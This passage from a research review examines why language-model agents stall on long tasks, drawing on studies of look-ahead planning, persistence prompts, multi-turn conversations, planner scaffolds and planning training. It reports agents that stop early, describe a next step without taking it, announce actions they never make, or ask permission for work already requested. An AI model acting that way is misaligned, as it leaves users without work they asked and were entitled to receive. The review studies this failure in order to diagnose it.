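This is a reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence that a model has planned its story. It doesn't prove that the choice of animal was still open, since the model still had the rest of the original prompt and might have worked out the same animal from it again.

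### Preparation or a by-product

A model might contain information about later words because training rewarded it for preparing them, or only because the same information helps it predict the next word. For example, a model writing about a bank robbery needs to represent the robbery to predict its next word, and that representation will also help it predict "police" three sentences later.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called these explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs. They separated them by changing how a model learns. In ordinary training, an error at one token also corrects the calculations at earlier tokens, because the network looks back at those tokens:

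total correction = Σᵢ Σⱼ₌ᵢ,ᵢ₊₁,… ∇ᵢℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the error at position j, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ is the correction it requires in the calculation at position i. The terms where j is greater than i reward preparation at position i for later positions. Wu and colleagues removed these terms in a method they call myopic training. The model can still use information from earlier tokens, but training no longer rewards the calculations at those tokens for being useful later.

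Ordinary training worked on an artificial problem that required preparation, while myopic training failed. On ordinary text, the difference was small. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an average error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't look back at earlier text at all. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore didn't depend on preparation that training rewarded. Such preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

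*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with an average error of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Probes could identify nouns and verbs about equally well in both, so training that rewards preparation seems to matter for coherent stories but not for basic syntax.

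Rofin and colleagues then removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on later predictions and on the next one:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high Q suggests that a feature mainly serves later tokens. But high-Q features were less useful for predicting tokens further on than features that mainly served the next token. If high-Q features were responsible for the model's look-ahead, they should have been especially useful for this. Rofin and colleagues conclude that look-ahead is largely a by-product.

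That conclusion is consistent with the rhyme study because it describes a general tendency in a small model, and Nainani and colleagues found that the instruction-trained version of that model improvised the couplet. A model can also act on information that arose as a by-product.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text might create more pressure to plan, but they did not test this.

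### From a line of verse to a heist

A rhyme is a single word in a known place, with choices narrowed by the first line, whereas a heist plot needs several events in the right order, some of which make later ones possible. None of these experiments found a representation of such a sequence. They don't rule one out, since most of them looked for single words or sounds, and none tested the models that later wrote valid plans of several hundred steps.

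A reasoning model can also write its plan down and consult it at every step, so it can produce long, valid plans even if it plans only a short way ahead in its activations. An agent working on a week-long task has to rely on written notes once the early text has left its context window.

Planning ahead internally doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. When five dogs became one, some of the small Qwen-3 models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb. Similarly, a model running the heist might represent the roof as the best way in, but too weakly to overcome a tendency to offer choices.

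Short-range planning could contribute to stalling. A model might plan a closing question, such as "Which route do you prefer?", before it starts its reply, then write a paragraph that leads to that question instead of advancing the story. Researchers could test both possibilities on a stalled story. They could strengthen the features for one route, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "accountant", or suppress those for the closing question, and see whether the crew enters the museum.

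## What changes in prompting, software and training do to the failure

Anyone can change a model's prompt, and developers can also change the software around it or its training. If a stalled model starts making progress after such a change, what the progress shows about its abilities depends on how much of the answer the change contained.

A reminder such as "keep going until the task is done" gives the model no information about the next step, since the same words would suit a heist story or a broken spreadsheet. If progress resumes after the reminder, the model must already have been able to find that step. The helpers prepared for Gemini in Pokémon, by contrast, supplied part of the solution.

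The timing of a reminder can also give an agent information. If a second model sends a general message such as "you are going in circles" only when that is true, it has already detected the loop, which the agent may have been unable to do. A reminder sent at the start or at fixed intervals avoids this problem.

### Telling the model to keep going

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a non-reasoning model from April 2025, lists three reminders for agents. The persistence reminder tells the model to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" before it hands back control. The second tells it to look things up with its tools instead of guessing. The third, which is optional, tells it to plan in writing before each tool call and reflect on the result.

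Together, the reminders raised GPT-4.1's score on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". Written planning alone added 4%. OpenAI gives no separate figure for persistence, and doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems when run in OpenAI's agent software. If that score includes the reminders, the score without them was about 46% if the increase was relative, or 35% if it was in percentage points.

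The persistence and tool-use reminders probably account for most of the gain, unless the three reminders work much better together. Testing all eight combinations would show what each contributes. The result is still good evidence of a prompting shortfall. None of the reminders describes a bug or a repair, so GPT-4.1 could evidently already fix problems that it had been leaving unfixed.

In OpenAI's sample run, the user reports only "Bug: Typerror...". GPT-4.1 replies that this is too vague to start debugging, but lists the project's files to look for clues instead of waiting for an answer. The prompt for that run includes an instruction to make any tool call the model announces. Two years earlier, Li and colleagues had used prompts to try to prevent the same kind of "flake reply", in which the model announces an action without taking it, in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

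### What the guides for newer models say

Agents still stop early in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model can run very long tasks with little guidance, but on complex unattended work it sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it. It may also ask permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to check its last paragraph before stopping and, if that paragraph is a plan or a promise, to do that work.

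Much of the effect comes from telling the model, in the opening sentence, that nobody is watching and that a question will block the work. This describes the model's circumstances, not how to do the task. Its success suggests that the model had been behaving as if a person were there to reply, which makes sense in a chat. But the fix can also make the model less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous. Anthropic does not report success rates with and without the fix.

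OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessors at staying coherent during long tasks, but also more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. OpenAI designed it this way to make it a better collaborator, and acknowledges that it may stop when users expect it to persist. A more capable model can therefore stop more often. For developers who want fewer pauses, OpenAI suggests telling the model to finish all authorised work before asking for the user's approval.

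Meanwhile, prompts have come to include less advice on how to do the work. Anthropic cut more than 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) from its coding tool Claude Code for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports no measurable loss on the company's coding tests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly advises developers to drop detailed procedures written for earlier models, which "needed more help staying on track", and to state the goal and when to stop. Newer models therefore seem to need less help with method, but many developers still have to tell them how independently to work.

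### Requests spread over several turns

Pushing a model to act can backfire if it doesn't yet have the information it needs. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to end up with 60. The answer is five hours, because he gains 12 an hour. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take the boy to be ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one detail per turn.

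The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including maths, code and database queries, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. After a wrong answer, the conversation continued as long as the user had details left to reveal, so models had chances to correct themselves. Average performance still fell from about 90% when the user gave the complete request at once to 65% when the user split it across turns. It fell even in two-turn conversations.

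Each model's best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs grew a lot. This suggests the models mostly kept the ability but used it less reliably. They tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that first attempt even after the user had supplied the real details. This is close to the opposite of stalling, though a user may likewise complain that the conversation is getting nowhere.

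Later studies found the same problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their single-message performance in multi-turn conversations. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) compared five models and found that scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.137 for Luna, 0.164 for Grok, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek and 0.224 for Qwen. The models that did best on complete requests didn't always lose the least.

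*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all its single-message performance in conversation. With some search methods, merging the conversation into one request closed the gap completely. Merging adds no new information, so in those cases the model could do the task and the conversation format caused the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability.

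A user with a stalled heist could try the same thing by opening a new chat with a single message that contains every decision so far. The new chat would also leave the stalled replies out of the context window, so an improvement wouldn't show whether the split request or the old replies had caused the stall.

### Feedback after every action

Software can also tell a model what each action did. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves planning by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 102 competition problems in Blocksworld. In one version, Haiku wrote a complete plan and a program checked it. If the plan failed, Haiku started again without being told why. In the other version, Haiku chose one action at a time, and the software reported the new position after each one. Haiku could also request a list of possible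 actions or go back to the start. Both versions had a limit of 180 seconds per problem.

| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plans, with retries | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| One action at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |
| Classical planner | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – |

Three extra problems solved in a single run are too few to show that the feedback helped, and each solution took 5.7 times as many tokens. Göbel and colleagues point out that the software told Haiku only whether an action was possible and whether it had reached the goal. A failed test can show a coding agent which part of its code is wrong, but Haiku had to judge its own progress and sometimes did so badly. It declared six problems unsolvable, but found valid plans for four of them when it wrote complete plans.

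The comparison may understate what step feedback can do. The version that wrote complete plans also had outside help from a checker, which let it keep trying until a plan passed. It made a median of 15 attempts on the problems it failed to solve. Working one action at a time is slower, so the time limit may have hurt the step-by-step version more.

Step feedback seems to help most when a model's main problem is losing track of the situation, as it was for GPT-4o in Wang and Kreminski's secret agent story. It helped much less on the 8-puzzle, where models still looped. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each action, which would test their explanation directly.

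Some coding tools already use an outside signal to prevent early stopping. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code attach a script that runs whenever the model tries to end its turn. The turn continues until the script's check passes, for example when the program's tests succeed. If the script blocks the model from stopping eight times in a row, the software lets it stop anyway. Without a limit, an agent with an impossible task might never stop.

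### Stories with a planner in charge

A test suite can't check a story, but a classical planner can keep it heading towards an ending. *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability* (Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Halberd. Its planner searches for sequences of actions that reach an ending the story's author wants, and it uses a language model to judge which actions the characters would plausibly take. This reverses the roles in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, where the model proposes plans and a program checks them.

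Halberd was compared with Sabre, a planner that checks for itself whether each character has a reason to act. If Tom buys a potion from a merchant, Sabre has to find one plan that shows what Tom gains and another that shows what the merchant gains, based on what each believes. The number of these extra searches grows quickly. Halberd instead describes the situation to the language model, lists the possible actions and asks which of them make sense.

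Sabre produced all 25 stories in the test. Halberd produced between 20 and 22, depending on which of four language models it used. If the model rejects an action that the ending depends on, the planner can no longer reach that ending. Halberd examined about 4,000 to 5,000 partial stories, compared with Sabre's 7.4 million, but each call to a language model is slow, so even its fastest version took almost five hours, while Sabre took three.

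Readers who compared pairs of stories chose Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times. These comparisons covered four of the five settings and excluded fantasy, where Halberd had completed only two of the five stories. Other readers marked individual actions that made no sense to them. They marked 32% of Halberd's actions and 21% of Sabre's, though they often disagreed with each other.

This is a workable design for someone who wants a finished heist story. The planner would make sure the crew reaches the vault, and the model would decide whether the safecracker would agree to enter through the sewers. Halberd doesn't show that the language model could have moved the story forward alone, because the planner did that. In an earlier experiment, Senanayake and Ware asked language models how many more actions an unfinished story needed, and the models did no better than a standard planning formula.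 A model that can't estimate how far away the ending is may have trouble moving the story towards it, much as Haiku did in Blocksworld.

### Training on planning problems

In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on planning problems makes it better at planning tasks it wasn't trained on. They generated problems of more than 30 types, such as rostering staff, allocating materials and routing deliveries. Each prompt contains all the necessary information, and a plan passes only if it meets every requirement on that problem's checklist. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92% of the individual requirements, but only 63% of its plans passed.

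The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 300 of these problems, using reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. They trained another copy on a similar number of problems that people had written from scratch. The table shows the percentage of fully correct plans on two travel-planning tests, followed by the average score on three tests of following complicated instructions.

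| Test | Before training | Trained on human-written problems | Trained on PlanningBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 28.9 | 33.9 | 46.9 |
| ChinaTravel | 50.9 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Instruction following (average) | 38.7 | 41.8 | 45.8 |

The gain on TravelPlanner is large for a test of 300 problems. But routing and travel is one of PlanningBench's six task families, so the travel problems were new but partly similar to those used in training. The instruction-following tests differ more from the training problems. Most of the improvement on them came from Collie, where the score rose from 38% to 53%. Scores on the other two tests rose by about four and two points.

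The kind of practice mattered more than its amount. A third copy, trained on generated problems with less clearly defined best answers, averaged 39.5% on instruction following, barely above the untrained model. Training on an early batch of about 1,000 problems brought no clear benefit and made instruction following worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that loosely defined problems reward plans for being partly right without teaching the model to make the parts fit together. The training method may add to this. If every attempt at a problem gets about the same partial credit, none scores much above or below the group's average, and the model has little to learn from.

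These results favour the training-shortfall explanation, because planning improved on new tests while the model's design stayed the same. They don't show whether training gave the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. They also don't measure stalling, since the task is always to write a finished plan from a prompt that contains everything the model needs.

### Training a model to plan a chapter

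It is harder to reward a model for planning a story, because no program can check whether a plot is good. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, got around this by using published novels. The model reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then writes a detailed plan for that next chapter. A second copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, calculates how probable the real next chapter is with and without the plan:

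I = [1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)] × 100

Here x is the story information, a is the plan and y is the real chapter. PPL is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. If a plan reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.6, I is 2 and the reward is 1, the maximum. The reward is 0.9 or 0.5 for smaller values of I, and 0 for values below 0.05.

Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, with 22 for training and four for the final test. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. People who work in creative writing then compared chapters written with the trained model's plans, chapters written with an untrained model's plans, and chapters written without any plan. These are the estimated chances, for the larger model, that a reader prefers the first of each pair:

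| | Trained plan over no plan (%) | Trained plan over untrained plan (%) | Untrained plan over no plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 | 72.2 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 | 68.8 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 | 57.1 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 | 66.7 |

Overall, readers preferred the chapters with trained plans. Plot is the measure closest to stalling, because readers judged whether events moved the story forward logically, and on plot the trained plans did barely better than no plan. That result fits poorly with the other two plot comparisons. Untrained plans clearly beat no plan, and trained plans beat untrained ones, so trained plans should have beaten no plan easily. Each comparison rests on only 20 judgements, so a few readers could account for the discrepancy.

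The synopsis also limits what the study can show about stalling, because it gave the model a rough outline of the chapter's events. The model had to fill in the details but never had to choose the next event. A version of the study without the synopsis would be closer to the heist.

Simply training the model to write the real chapters made it repeat itself so much that Gurung and Lapata had to cut the worst passages before showing its writing to readers, who still preferred every alternative. Further training can therefore create loops as well as remove them.

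### Whether training can replace the scaffold

Some people argue that training can build in any behaviour that a simple scaffold can bring out of a model. If a fixed reminder gets an agent to finish its work, the underlying model can already produce the right behaviour when prompted. Developers could save the successful transcripts, delete the reminder from them and train the model on the rest. The model should then learn to continue without being told. On this view, success with a scaffold and success after training both show that the model already had the ability but did not use it by default.

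In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) did something very similar for requests spread over several turns. Their five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, did at least 31% worse on split requests than on complete ones. In the main stage of training, one copy of a model saw the whole request in a single message, while another copy received it piece by piece. Training adjusted the second copy to bring its probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the first copy's, and no stronger model supplied any answers.

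They measured the result in two ways. S is the original model's score on complete requests, M is its score on split requests, and M′ is the trained model's score on split requests.

share of single-message performance reached = M′ / S

share of the gap closed = (M′ − M) / (S − M)

A hypothetical model with scores of S = 80, M = 50 and M′ = 77 would reach 96% of its single-message performance and close 90% of the gap. On school maths problems, the models tested reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance and closed 75% to 100% of the gap.

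Chen and colleagues first used example conversations to train the models to hold back or ask for details when information was missing. This stopped the models from answering too soon, but they then tended to hold back too much, which the main stage of training had to correct. Training a model to ask more questions could easily make it stall.

The main objection to the argument is that each fix may cover only the cases in the training examples. Chen and colleagues trained their models on maths, then had to train them further for database queries and tool requests, for up to six hours on one specialised chip. That is little computing time, but somebody first had to notice that those tasks needed further training. The reinforcement learning on bandit problems had a similar limit, because Schmied and colleagues tested each model on the kind of game it was trained on.

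A deeper version of the objection is that a transcript shows an agent checking its work or dropping a failed approach, but not how the agent could have known when to do so. A model might learn to produce the visible steps and still miss the right moment for them in an unfamiliar task. If a watcher had chosen those moments, deleting its messages from the transcripts would also remove the clearest sign of why the agent changed course.

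The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. PlanningBench improved scores on some tests unlike its training problems, which is more than we would expect if the objection were right. Anthropic's shorter system prompt also suggests that newer models handle many situations that once needed a specific rule, though the company doesn't say what in their training made the difference. The habit of stopping early has persisted longer, but OpenAI's decision to make GPT-6 Astra ask more questions shows that some of it is deliberate. Training can't produce a single default that suits everyone, because an agent running overnight and an assistant in a chat need different ones.

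A direct test would be to train a model on successful coding transcripts with the reminders removed, then count how often it stalls in stories and event planning. If it stalls less there too, it has learned a general habit. If it stalls less only in coding, the objection is right about that kind of training. The researchers should then put the reminder back into the story prompts. If the reminder moves the story forward when training did not, the model has the ability but the training did not carry over to stories.
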